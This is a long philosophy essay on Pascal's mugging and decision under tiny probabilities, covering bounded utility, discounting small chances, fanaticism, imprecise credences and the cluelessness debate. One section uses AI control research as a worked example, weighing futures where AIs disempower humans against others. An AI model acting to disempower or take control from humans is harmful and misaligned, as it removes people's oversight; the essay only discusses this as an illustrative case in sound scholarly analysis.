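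A dogmatic prior doesn't refute this result. If Maya knew the odds, a reckless theory would still imply that she should take the bet. The prior only makes her confident that she will never face such a bet. Its defenders on the Effective Altruism Forum think this is enough for practical purposes. They point out that under this prior, ordinary long shots such as voting can still be worth taking. In a close election among N voters, one vote has roughly a 1/N chance of deciding a result that affects N people, and the voter has good evidence for both figures.

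The obvious objection is that this is wishful thinking. People should work out what is true and then decide what to do, not choose their beliefs to avoid an awkward decision. Defenders reply that everyone already does something similar. Someone who starts by treating every sequence of coin tosses as equally likely can never learn from experience, like Lindley's scientist with her hundred 0s. To learn, people have to assume in advance that simple patterns are more likely. They can't justify this assumption by its past success without arguing in a circle. They adopt it because they can't do without it, and defenders of dogmatic priors say the same of theirs.

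The comparison fails in an important way, because a preference for simple patterns lets Maya learn from 25 nights of watching a lamp, while a prior of one over a googolplex prevents her from learning anything about the mugger's promise, even from a hole in the sky. Some defenders recommend giving zero credence to being able to affect an infinite amount of value. If Maya did that, no evidence could change her mind. She could wake up in what looked like heaven, live there for a million years, and still have to be certain that nothing she did could make an infinite difference.

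One defender accepts this by redefining probability. On his view, a credence only describes how someone bets, so assigning zero to an infinite payoff means that he won't act on it, not that he thinks it is impossible. This makes assigning zero much less arrogant, but it also means he has given no reason to disbelieve the mugger. He has only decided not to pay, and Maya could decide the same without changing her credences, by changing how much she values a vast payoff or how much weight she gives to a tiny chance.

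## Bounded utility and ignoring very small probabilities

Maya can keep her credence in the mugger's promise and change how she makes decisions. She could limit how much any outcome matters to her, or treat small enough probabilities as zero when deciding. Both ideas go back to early eighteenth-century letters between mathematicians about the St Petersburg game.

### A limit on value

In a 1728 letter to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who had invented the St. Petersburg game, Gabriel Cramér wrote that a sensible man gets no more pleasure from 20 million coins than from 10 million (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*). Suppose no prize is worth more than 2²⁴ units, or about 17 million. The first 24 possible lengths of the game still contribute one unit each to its expected value, but all the longer ones together contribute only one more, so the game is worth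 25 units instead of an infinite amount.

Cramer also considered a milder rule, on which the value of an amount of money is its square root. His version of the game is then worth about 2.9 units, but Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring the paradox back. If the game pays 4ⁿ coins instead of 2ⁿ, the square roots are 2ⁿ and the expected utility is infinite again. To avoid the paradox however fast the prizes grow, utility has to be bounded, meaning that no outcome, however large, can take it past a fixed limit.

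A simple bounded curve for the value of saving N lives is

U(N) = N / (N + k)

The limit is 1, and utility reaches half of it at k lives. As long as N is far below k, each life adds almost exactly 1/k, so Maya counts a hundred lives as almost a hundred times as good as one. Suppose k is 10 billion and her wallet is worth a ten-thousandth of a life to her. Losing it then lowers her utility by 10⁻¹⁴. The table shows the expected gain from the mugger's offer at two credences.

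| Lives promised | U(N) | Credence 10⁻¹² | Credence 10⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 10⁻¹⁶, refuse | 10⁻²⁴, refuse |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻¹³, pay | 5 × 10⁻²¹, refuse |
| A googol | almost 1 | 10⁻¹², pay | 10⁻²⁰, refuse |
| A googolplex | almost 1 | 10⁻¹², pay | 10⁻²⁰, refuse |

The offer can never be worth more than her credence multiplied by the limit. She should therefore refuse every promise, whatever its size, if

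credence < cost / limit

which here is 10⁻¹⁴. This is a great help with a hypothesis she has only just thought of. She no longer has to choose between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻³⁰, because both are below 10⁻¹⁴. But the bound doesn't protect her if her credence is one in a trillion. She will then pay for any promise above about 100 million lives, although the mugger gains almost nothing by raising a googol to a googolplex.

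Yudkowsky's original mugger made a threat, so Maya also needs a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas find this harder to accept than a limit on good outcomes, because another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less when it follows many others.

### McGee's bets

De Blanc's theorem gives one reason to bound utility, since expected utilities may otherwise fail to converge. The philosopher Vann McGee gave another in *An Airtight Dutch Book* (1999). In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) present his argument as a series of bets, with payoffs in units of utility, on a fair coin tossed until it lands tails.

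| | Never tails | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Tails on toss 4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −1 | +3 | | | | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | | −4 | +9 | | | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | | −10 | +21 | | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | | −22 | +45 | 0.0625 |

The series goes on forever, with stakes that slightly more than double each time. Every bet has a positive expected value, so an expected-utility maximiser accepts each one. But in every column, the loss on one bet is one unit larger than the gain on the bet before. If the first tails comes on toss 4, for example, bet 4 gains 45 units and bet 5 loses 46. Anyone who takes all the bets is therefore certain to lose one unit.

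A bound on utility prevents this, because the stakes can't keep growing. If no gain can be worth more than 45 units, the series has to stop at bet 4. The four bets together are then worth about 1.94 units, and the loss is no longer certain.

Arntzenius and colleagues reply that when there are infinitely many bets, someone can want each one without being committed to wanting them all. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking any given piece than leaving it, but taking them all is a disaster. No outcome in this story has to be enormously valuable, so bounding utility doesn't remove the puzzle.

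In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky adds that any finite number of McGee's bets is worth taking, and that finite packages are a poor guide to the infinite one because it is so different. A reader objected that this treats a sure loss as rational. The reader wanted the value of a package to equal the sum of the values of its parts, as it does when utility is bounded.

The reply is weaker when the bets arrive one at a time. A gambler who can't commit himself in advance will accept each bet and end up losing. Arntzenius and colleagues say that he has made no irrational choice and loses only because he can't bind himself to a plan. Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and should be rejected. But McGee's argument needs infinitely many bets, and nobody will ever be offered them. De Blanc's theorem is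 a better reason to worry about unbounded utility, because the problem it describes can arise in a single choice.

### Where the limit comes from

If k is 10⁵⁰ instead of 10 billion, the mugger can get Maya's wallet unless her credence is below 10⁻⁵⁴. A low limit protects her from more muggers but makes her care less about large numbers that might really be at stake. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong post in favour of bounded utility, argued that a limit within practical reach looks like ordinary insensitivity to scale, while one as large as the numbers that need up-arrow notation makes no practical difference.

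The post's author sets the limit on utility somewhat above the best future they hope humanity will have, and defends this choice by introspection. When they imagine a utopia and try to improve it, each change seems to add less value than the one before. This is some evidence about one person's values. But a utilitarian who thinks that improving a million lives is a million times as good as improving one cannot appeal to such an experience, and would have to change her view of ordinary cases to accept a bounded utility function.

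Outcomes near the limit are almost equally good, which leads to strange choices. On Maya's curve, saving 10²⁰ lives has a utility of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, so she would refuse an extra one-in-a-billion risk to save a googolplex instead. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a coin toss in which heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. The prize on heads can be raised to 10⁸⁰ years in exchange for one more second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the limit, the extra second outweighs all the extra years.

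### Value in other galaxies

A person's distance from the limit may also depend on things she can't affect. Suppose Maya counts every flourishing life, wherever it is, and astronomers discover that other galaxies contain 10³⁰ of them.

| Lives elsewhere | Utility left to gain | Cost of the wallet | Refuse if credence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁴ | 10⁻³⁴ |

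Discovering that the universe is crowded reduces the value of her wallet much more than the value of what the mugger can offer. With a credence of 10⁻²⁰, she should refuse him if the universe is empty but pay him if it is crowded.

She can avoid this by choosing a curve that approaches its limit faster, such as 1 − 2^(−N/k). The cost and the possible gain then shrink by the same factor, so the lives elsewhere make no difference as long as she knows how many there are. But Beckstead and Thomas show that uncertainty brings the problem back. Suppose there is some chance that a distant galaxy contains a vast number of good lives. Maya can choose between two plans:

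- The first creates the same number of lives here, with a tiny probability, and can succeed only if the distant galaxy is empty.
- The other creates a trillion times as many, with a trillion times the probability, but can succeed only if the distant galaxy is full.

If the full galaxy already brings the world near the limit, the lives the second plan would create add almost nothing. The first plan can then rank higher, even though the second seems far better.

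Bounded utility can also lead people to take long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was good too. The citizens can give everyone alive a modest benefit, or they can help a few people in a way that works only if the historians are wrong. If the historians are right, the world is already so close to the upper limit on utility that the benefit to everyone adds very little. The citizens may therefore do better to try to help the few, even though the attempt will almost certainly fail.

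### Treating a small chance as none

Maya might keep her values and instead give less weight to improbable outcomes. To stop the mugger, she needs the weight to reach zero while the probability is still positive. If she only reduced the weight, say by squaring every probability before multiplying, 10⁻²⁰ would become 10⁻⁴⁰, and he would just have to make his promise 10²⁰ times larger.

In a 1714 letter, Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that very improbable cases should be "neglected and assumed to be zero". Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and named it Nicolausian discounting. He recommends rounding very small probabilities down to zero before calculating expected utility, however large the payoffs. He argues that in the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging, a person who maximises expected utility will very probably end up poor and close to death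 for nothing. Pruss (2023) observes that an expected-utility maximiser would accept a decade of torture to play even a finite version of the St Petersburg game, if the limit on tosses is high enough.

Unlike a prior of one over a googolplex, Monton's rule lets Maya learn. Suppose she ignores chances below one in a billion and gives the mugger a credence of 10⁻²⁰. If the sky opens and the likelihood ratio is 10¹⁵, her credence rises to about 10⁻⁵ and she has to take him seriously. But the rule doesn't limit how much a promise can count once its probability is above the threshold, so a promise of a googolplex lives is now worth giving up almost anything for. On her bounded curve, any promise would be worth at most 100,000 lives at that credence.

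It is hard to say where the threshold should be. The Effective Altruism Forum's article *Pascal's Mugging* asks why it shouldn't be ten times higher or lower, and *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* remarks that people have discussed principled thresholds surprisingly little. Any sharp threshold also has an odd effect, as Beckstead and Thomas point out: an action with a probability just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than one with a probability just above it of creating a single life.

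Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a different reason to round down, which is that our evidence is usually too coarse to fix the probability of a very unlikely outcome. This seems right about the mugger, and it explains why nobody needs to round down the chance of a royal flush, which we can calculate. But if we can't tell 10⁻²⁰ from 10⁻³⁰, we have reason to distrust both figures, and the same reason to distrust zero, which is equally precise.

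### Dividing a risk until it disappears

A person can describe the same risk as large or small. *Pascal's Mugging* uses the example of a 1 in 100 chance of human extinction per century, which is about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Someone who ignores any probability below one in a billion would worry about this risk when it is stated per century and ignore it when it is stated per minute.

Pruss (2022) describes a lottery in *How to discount small probabilities* in which every outcome is improbable. A machine picks a whole number at random between −1 and some very large number, and the player wins that many dollars, or loses one dollar if the number is −1. The game is clearly worth playing. But if the range is large enough, each number has a probability below the threshold, so a player who ignores all such outcomes has none left to evaluate.

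Newly considered hypotheses make this problem worse. Suppose Maya buys an electric heater and it occurs to her for the first time that it might start a fire while she is asleep. She gives this a credence of 4 in a million for tonight. She ignores only probabilities below 1 in a million, so she unplugs the heater. Then she thinks about how the fire could start.

| How she describes it | Credence in each possibility | What she does |
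|---|---|---|
| "The heater starts a fire" | 4 in a million | Unplugs it |
| Eight causes, such as a worn cable, a faulty thermostat or dust | 0.5 in a million | Leaves it on |

Suppose someone ignores any risk whose probability is below a threshold. If she divides the risk of a fire into eight possible causes, each may fall below the threshold, so she stops worrying even though the fire is no less likely. Familiar hazards usually have a customary description, often with matching statistics. A new hypothesis has no customary description, and thinking about it tends to divide it further. Someone who wants her to ignore a risk can help her divide it. A mugger who wants her to take his claim seriously can instead group it with similar possibilities, by asking how likely it is that anyone she ever meets will have vast powers of any kind.

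Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring a possibility also affects unrelated choices. If Maya treats the fire as having zero probability, she won't pay a penny to insure against it, even if the insurer would rebuild her whole street.

Pruss proposes a repair similar to Beckstead and Thomas's. A person ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, rather than every improbable outcome. An outcome is extreme if the probability of doing that badly or worse, or that well or better, is below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas call this tail discounting, and they use the extremes to break ties. In Pruss's lottery, trimming 1% from each end leaves the average almost unchanged. If all heater fires are equally bad, Maya counts a 4 in a million chance of fire however many causes she lists. Pruss (2022) gets the same result by rounding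 probabilities very close to 1 up to 1 and the smallest down to 0.

Tail discounting deals with lists of causes but not with repeated risks. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, Maya could ignore the small risk of not looking each time she crossed a road, even though over a lifetime it adds up to a serious chance of an accident. To avoid this, she would have to apply the rule to the habit instead of to each crossing, and then decide how many of her choices belong together and whether a lifetime of refusing muggers counts as one habit.

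### The devil's tickets

Bounded utility and tail discounting have different faults, but Beckstead and Thomas show that any attempt to avoid reckless gambles has unwelcome consequences. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999. Each further exchange multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

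| Exchanges | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.00005 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each exchange looks like a bargain, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with any good outcome for certain.
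2. Suppose that a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. A theory that denies this is timid.
3. By repeating such exchanges, one can bring the probability down from 1 to any positive number in finitely many steps, and each prospect is better than the one before.
4. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first. The theory then recommends giving up the certain outcome for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormous, which makes it reckless.

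A person must therefore be timid, be reckless or give up transitivity. Expected utility theory is reckless if utility is unbounded and timid if it is bounded. Someone with a utility curve like Maya's, where 100 years of happy life is half as good as the limit, would stop after five exchanges, with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million also has to stop, but only after about 13,800 exchanges, when she is almost certain to die.

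Timidity is hard to defend even when the payoff is already unlikely. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. Engineers can redesign the machine to save 10,000, but it will then fail 1% of the time and save only 999. A second redesign, with the same failure rate, saves 100,000 when it works and 998 when it fails. After 1,000 such redesigns, the machine saves 10^1,003 lives if it works and none if it fails, and the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. A timid theory implies that, in some case like this, the final machine is no better than the original, even though every change seemed an obvious improvement.

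Recklessness conflicts with a principle that seems just as obvious: if one prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than the other prospect. Suppose there are two tickets, each for a separate play of the St Petersburg game. Whatever the second ticket pays, an expected-utility maximiser would rather have the first, still unplayed. Yet the tickets are equally good before anyone tosses a coin. Beckstead and Thomas construct a gamble of this kind for every reckless theory, using only transitivity and the principle that one prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

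They leave the third option, giving up transitivity, largely to others. It would let Maya approve of every exchange and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first, but it wouldn't tell her when to stop. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) suggests setting the theory aside when values become huge. That may be sensible, but someone holding the devil's ticket still has to accept or refuse the next exchange.

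### Accepting long odds

Some philosophers accept recklessness, which they usually call fanaticism. In an example from *Expected Value Fanaticism*, a fanatic gives up a guaranteed utopia for a tiny chance of a "Mega Utopia" that is good enough. Hayden Wilkinson defended this view in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), mainly by showing what people must accept to reject it.

One of his arguments is that, with bounded utility, the better choice can depend on scale. Suppose Maya can save 100 lives for certain or take an even chance of saving 300. On her bounded curve, the gamble is better. If both numbers are multiplied by 10 billion, the certain option has a utility of 0.99 and the gamble only about 0.5, so she should take the certain option. This change is odd because the two choices have the same structure. A rule with a fixed probability threshold can give the same answer at every scale,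 but then a tiny difference in probability near the threshold can outweigh any difference in value.

Another argument concerns ancient Egypt. Maya doesn't know how much good there was in the lives of the ancient Egyptians, and nothing she does now can change it. Suppose she adds this unknown amount to the value of both a safe option and a long shot. Wilkinson shows that if her uncertainty is wide enough, the long shot can give her at least as good a chance of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some. It is then hard to justify choosing the safe option. But if she dislikes long shots and an Egyptologist tells her the true figure, she will prefer the safe option again, whatever the figure is. She must either let the happiness of ancient Egyptians affect her choice or go against a preference she knows she would have if she were better informed.

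These arguments make it harder to reject long shots on principle, but they don't show that Maya should pay the mugger. A fanatic compares long shots with each other, and if she thinks a medical charity or a research laboratory has a better chance of saving as many lives, she should give her wallet to them instead. But to make that comparison, she needs a credence for each option. With bounded utility, Maya didn't have to choose between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻³⁰ for a claim she had never heard before. If Wilkinson is right, she has to choose, and her choice may determine everything she does.

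### Ord's infinite numbers

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody needs to bound utility just to cope with infinite sums, because better arithmetic can handle them. Standard mathematics assigns the same infinite value to 1 + 1 + 1 + … and 2 + 2 + 2 + …. Ord uses the hyperreal numbers, which include many different infinite numbers, and identifies each sum with its sequence of running totals:

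1 + 1 + 1 + … has the totals 1, 2, 3, …, and Ord calls this number ω

2 + 2 + 2 + … has the totals 2, 4, 6, …, which is 2ω

For the St Petersburg game, he goes through the possible utilities in order and adds each one's contribution. Only the powers of 2 contribute anything, so the running totals begin 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3. They grow like the logarithm of the position, so the game is worth roughly log₂ ω, which is infinite but far smaller than ω. A 50% chance of playing is now worth half as much as playing, so Maya can compare the two.

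The method has drawbacks. Adding the game's contributions toss by toss gives ω instead of log₂ ω, so the answer depends on the order in which they are added. A ticket for the game is still worth more than any prize it can pay. The method also leaves the sign of some sums undecided. For example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is infinite, but whether it is positive or negative depends on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreals. If the hypotheses about Maya's parcel alternate between vast gains and vast losses in a similar way, Ord's method may not determine whether ordering a replacement is better than waiting.

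Using hyperreals doesn't help with finite muggings either. A 10⁻³²³ chance of saving a googolplex lives has a finite expected value, which is the same in the hyperreals. Ord acknowledges that his theory is fanatical about infinite payoffs and that large enough finite ones cause similar trouble. He thinks the answer, if there is one, probably lies in limits on how much morality can demand. On that view, Maya might be permitted to keep her wallet even if paying the mugger would be the better act.

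## Declining to give a precise probability

Maya has no good reason to choose either 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻³⁰ over the other as her credence in the mugger. She could decline to choose and say only that her credence lies between the two. Philosophers call a range or set of probabilities, instead of one number, an imprecise credence. Many everyday opinions are like this. Duncan (2003) observes in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?* that few people selling a house think they have a 0.637 chance of getting the asking price. Many would still say they are at least as likely as not to get it, which is a range from 1/2 to 1.

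### Choosing with a range

When Maya first thought of the helpful neighbour hypothesis, she couldn't say whether its probability should be 0.10 or 0.50. Suppose she assigns it the whole range from 0.05 to 0.50 and keeps delay and theft in their old ratio of 3 to 2. Ordering a replacement is still worth −30 units, while waiting is now worth between −38 (at probability 0.05) and −20 (at 0.50).

Under a common rule called maximality, one act is better than another only if it has the higher expected utility on every probability in the set. Ordering has the higher expected utility at the bottom of this range and waiting has it at the top, so neither is better. They are incomparable rather than equally good, because if they were equally good, a discount of one unit on the replacement would make ordering better. Even at −29, ordering has lower expected utility than waiting at the top of the range.

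Evidence can make the options comparable again. Maya updates her range by conditionalizing each probability in it. Suppose she finds a card by the letterbox that is ten times as probable if the neighbour has the parcel as under either of the other explanations. Her range rises to between 0.34 and 0.91, and waiting is now better at every probability in it.

### Hájek's agnostic

The philosopher Alan Hájek used imprecise credences against Pascal's wager. In Duncan's account of the argument, Hájek imagines an agnostic whose credence in God ranges from 0 to some number x. At every probability in that range above zero, believing has infinite expected utility. At zero, its expected utility is only that of a believer's life in a world without God. If she would be happier in that world as a non-believer, non-belief has the higher expected utility at zero, so rationality doesn't require her to believe.

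Her escape depends on her range including zero, because evidence can't raise a probability of zero. Suppose her range is 0 to 0.01, and she sees something a million times more probable if God exists than if he doesn't. The top of the range rises to 0.9999, but the bottom stays at zero, for the same reason that Maya could never have come to suspect a thief if she had started at zero.

Duncan, who isn't a believer, calls this dogmatism. He says that a booming voice from above, followed by a proof of Goldbach's conjecture written in the sky, would change his mind, whereas no experience could make Hájek's agnostic believe. Hájek had suggested that such a range might simply reflect the bets a person is willing to make. Duncan replies that this describes some people without showing that they are rational, and asks whether anyone could sensibly refuse to risk a penny on a bet that pays $100 million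 if God exists. Maximality at least permits the agnostic to take the bet, but it also permits her to refuse it, whatever it pays and whatever she has seen.

Duncan points out that no experience could ever change a range from 0 to 1, which might seem the natural way to express complete ignorance about a new hypothesis. Excluding zero but keeping every number above it doesn't help much, because a finite likelihood ratio still leaves some of those numbers arbitrarily close to zero. To learn from evidence, Maya needs a range whose lower end is a definite distance above zero.

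### The mugger and the lower end

That is what the mugger wants. Suppose Maya puts no limit on the value of lives and values her wallet at a ten-thousandth of a life. The table shows her expected gain from paying, in lives.

| Credence in the mugger | Promise of 10²⁴ lives | Promise of a googol lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10⁻²⁰ | −0.0001 to 10,000 | −0.0001 to 10⁸⁰ |
| 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ | −0.000099 to 10,000 | 10⁷⁰ to 10⁸⁰ |

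Refusing is worth 0. If the expected value of paying ranges from below 0 to above it, she may pay or refuse. But if the lowest probability in her range is 10⁻³⁰, any promise of more than 10²⁶ lives makes paying better on every probability, and she has to hand over the wallet. If the lowest probability is zero, no promise can oblige her to pay, but neither can any evidence, even the mugger tearing open the sky.

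She can avoid both results if her set contains a prior that combines the leverage and complexity penalties. On that prior the offer is worth almost nothing, whatever he promises, so she may refuse. Strong enough evidence would still make paying worthwhile, even on that prior. When she had a single credence, the leverage penalty protected her only if she was almost perfectly certain of it. Now she only has to count a prior with that penalty as one reasonable prior among several. This seems to me the best use of imprecision against the mugger, though it only permits her to refuse and doesn't give her a reason to.

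Duncan wants rules that settle more cases than this. He describes two free lottery tickets:

- Ticket A pays $3,000, with a chance somewhere between 0 and 2/3.
- Ticket B pays $5,997, with a chance somewhere between 1/3 and 1.

Ticket A's expected value runs from $0 to $2,000 and ticket B's from $1,999 to $5,997. Hájek's rule for comparing whole ranges makes the choice indeterminate because the ranges overlap by a dollar. Maximality gives the same result if the two chances can vary independently. Duncan thinks B is plainly the better ticket. He proposes treating the possible expected values like unknown outcomes and applying the rules that decision theorists use when they have no probabilities.

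Most of those rules favour paying the mugger. If Maya minimises the most she could regret, she should pay, because refusing a googol lives could mean losing 10⁸⁰ of them in expectation. Taking a weighted average of the best and worst expected values also favours paying. Under maximin, which compares only the worst expected values, she should refuse a promise, but if the mugger makes a threat instead, the worst case lies in refusing. In Duncan's example of a God who punishes non-believers, if the punishment is 1,000 times as bad as holding a false belief, maximin permits non-belief only when the top of the probability range is 1/1,000 or less. A mugger can always lower that limit by threatening something worse.

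### DiGiovanni's argument

The mugger's promise is an unusual case, but almost any act might have enormous consequences that nobody has thought of. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that this leaves people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time, with no way to compare their options. He developed the argument in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) and later divided it into three premises in *Cluelessness* (2026):

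1. **Normative.** To be justified in preferring act A to act B on impartial grounds, a person must in some sense expect that an idealised version of herself, who could weigh up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. **Conceptual.** If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no argument for expecting A's value to be higher than B's, lower or the same. The two are then incomparable.
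3. **Empirical.** Our understanding of the consequences of any two acts is that coarse.

It follows that nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any act to any other. DiGiovanni thinks people can still be guided by honesty, compassion and other values that don't depend on adding up an act's effects over the whole future.

Much of his case concerns the empirical premise. Many consequences of our acts have never occurred to us, and the ones we have thought of are often broad categories that cover very different futures. People also tend to notice hypotheses that interest them or that their friends discuss, so the possibilities they know about aren't representative of the rest. New considerations have also reversed earlier verdicts, which suggests that more reversals will come. For example, the verdict on campaigns against beef was reversed by the consideration that people would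 eat smaller animals instead.

DiGiovanni argues against assuming that the unknown good and bad consequences cancel out, because the next discovery would upset the balance. Someone who learns of a new way her plan could backfire should also revise her opinion of what else she has missed, and she has no reason to think the revisions will balance exactly.

His worked example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have the wrong goals. He considers which kinds of future might become permanent and how the research might change the probability of each. The table's two right-hand columns differ only in how good a future run by benevolent humans would be.

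| Future | Change in probability | Value, first guess | Value, second guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs that have disempowered humans | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans in charge | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans in charge | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The research looks good on the first guess and harmful on the second. In other versions, it looks harmful because it makes an AI takeover more likely, perhaps by making companies complacent. DiGiovanni says he made the numbers up, and that their arbitrariness is his point, since nobody has grounds for narrower ranges.

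The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the ranges. If the other figures stay the same, anyone confident that the benevolent future is worth more than 1.42 should favour the research. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for instance, doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how badly such work could backfire. He does accept that people can compare acts when they understand the mechanisms and have a record of success, so Maya can still decide about the parcel if all she cares about is Saturday's birthday.

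### West's bound

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for replies, which drew 76 essays. According to *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Aldred, 2026), the judges, who included DiGiovanni, said the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds.

West, who regards unawareness as a shortage of computation, tried to calculate how worried a person should be. Let v be her current estimate of how much better A is than B, and let R be the sum of the squared changes she expects in that estimate if she keeps thinking. Then

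chance that further thought reverses the verdict ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

| v²/R | Chance of reversal at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

The formula assumes that she can't predict which way her estimate will move. If she could foresee that more thought would lower it, she should lower it now, much as Steele and Stefánsson's Awareness Reflection requires. Her estimate is then the average of the estimates she might reach, and R is the variance around that average. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability that a quantity will fall a given distance below its average. If v is 3 and R is 1, the chance that more thought will eliminate the advantage is at most 10%. In that worst case, there is a 90% chance that more thought will instead raise the estimate by a third of a unit.

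She also needs a figure for R. Suppose the considerations have moved her estimate by 40, 20 and 10, and she expects each further change to be half the size of the last. R is then the sum of the squares of the remaining changes, 25 + 6.25 + …, or about 33. If her estimate is now 20, the chance of a reversal is at most 8%. But if she expects ten more changes of 10 each, R is 1,000 and the upper limit rises to 71%.

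West therefore has to assume that people tend to think of the important considerations early. Someone choosing between two research projects will think about how useful the results would be long before she wonders which project her friend Bob would find cooler. Bob's opinion may turn out to matter more, if he becomes an influential politician, but West claims only that people can roughly predict what will change their minds by their own standards.

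If he is right, people who think hard about a question should rarely notice a decisive point much later if it follows from facts they already had. West finds that the most convincing reversals came from new facts. An answer in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread with DiGiovanni, says that clear reversals are hard to find in work on the far future because most people in that field already admit to great uncertainty. A contributor to *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip* cites alchemists who sought eternal life and found gunpowder, and doubts that even a perfectly rational being in their position could have foreseen modern warfare. More thinking wouldn't have revealed this harm, so the example barely counts against West's formula, but it gives good reason to doubt that the formula covers everything that matters.

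Buhler and Afonso doubted the comparison with chess. West answered that Cantelli's inequality holds whatever the game, but he agreed that any estimate of R relies on past experience being a fair guide. He also accepts that R may be too large for the limit to be useful.

I see two further difficulties. First, West writes that "we clearly know v", which DiGiovanni denies. If a person's estimate of the advantage is a range from −5 to 20, the formula gives no single answer. Second, the stakes can be vast. Suppose she thinks there is a 10⁻³⁰ chance that further thought will change her estimate by a googol lives. That possibility alone adds 10¹⁷⁰ to R, so she could rule out a reversal with 90% confidence only if A already looked better by 3 × 10⁸⁵ lives. Unless utility is bounded, which would keep R finite, West's method is as vulnerable to remote and enormous possibilities as expected utility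 was.

### Is unanimity the right test?

Other replies accept imprecise credences and question DiGiovanni's use of maximality. An essay by Elliott Thornley, listed in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), concerns third actions and mixed actions. To illustrate its main idea, suppose Maya's credence that a new drug works runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and she has three plans. The first saves 10 lives only if the drug works, the second saves 10 only if it doesn't, and the third saves 4 either way. Maximality doesn't rule out the third plan, since each of the others does worse at some probability in the range. Yet tossing a coin to choose between the first two saves 5 lives in expectation, whatever the probability. Maya is therefore justified in preferring the coin toss to the third plan, and DiGiovanni's conclusion that no such preference is ever justified is too strong.

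One judge found this argument neat but doubted it would guide many real choices. People would have to identify which acts are best under at least one probability in the set, and such an act can look terrible under all the others.

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) objects that maximality depends too much on outliers. If 999 probabilities favour A and one favours B, the acts are incomparable, but drawing the set's boundary slightly differently, so that it excludes the one favouring B, makes A simply better. He prefers to say that an act can be better to a greater or lesser degree. One measure he considers divides the difference between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges of expected value by half the ranges' combined width. A score of 1 or more means that the ranges don't overlap.

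The graded measure is appealing for ordinary choices. With the mugger, however, the value of paying ranges from −0.0001 to 10⁸⁰ and the value of refusing is exactly 0, so paying scores just below 1. A lower end of zero at least left Maya free to keep her wallet, but the graded measure comes as close as possible to requiring her to give it up.

### Leaving some people out of the sum

The normative premise requires a person to weigh all the consequences together. An essay on "bottom-up bracketing", which the judges also praised, starts from individuals instead. Under this approach, we consider whether an act would be better or worse for each person, and set aside everyone for whom the answer is unclear. If the act is better for at least one of the remaining people and worse for none of them, it should be preferred. The essay argues that altruistic reasons come from particular people, so an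 overall total shouldn't override the only person with a definite complaint.

On this view, Maya can buy a hungry man a meal without first forecasting its effects on other galaxies. She may also be able to ignore the mugger. If she can't tell whether paying him would help or harm each of the googolplex people he talks about, she sets them all aside, and the only definite effect left is the loss of her wallet. But this requires her to be unsure how paying would affect each person, not just doubtful that the person exists. A sufficiently convincing mugger could remove that uncertainty.

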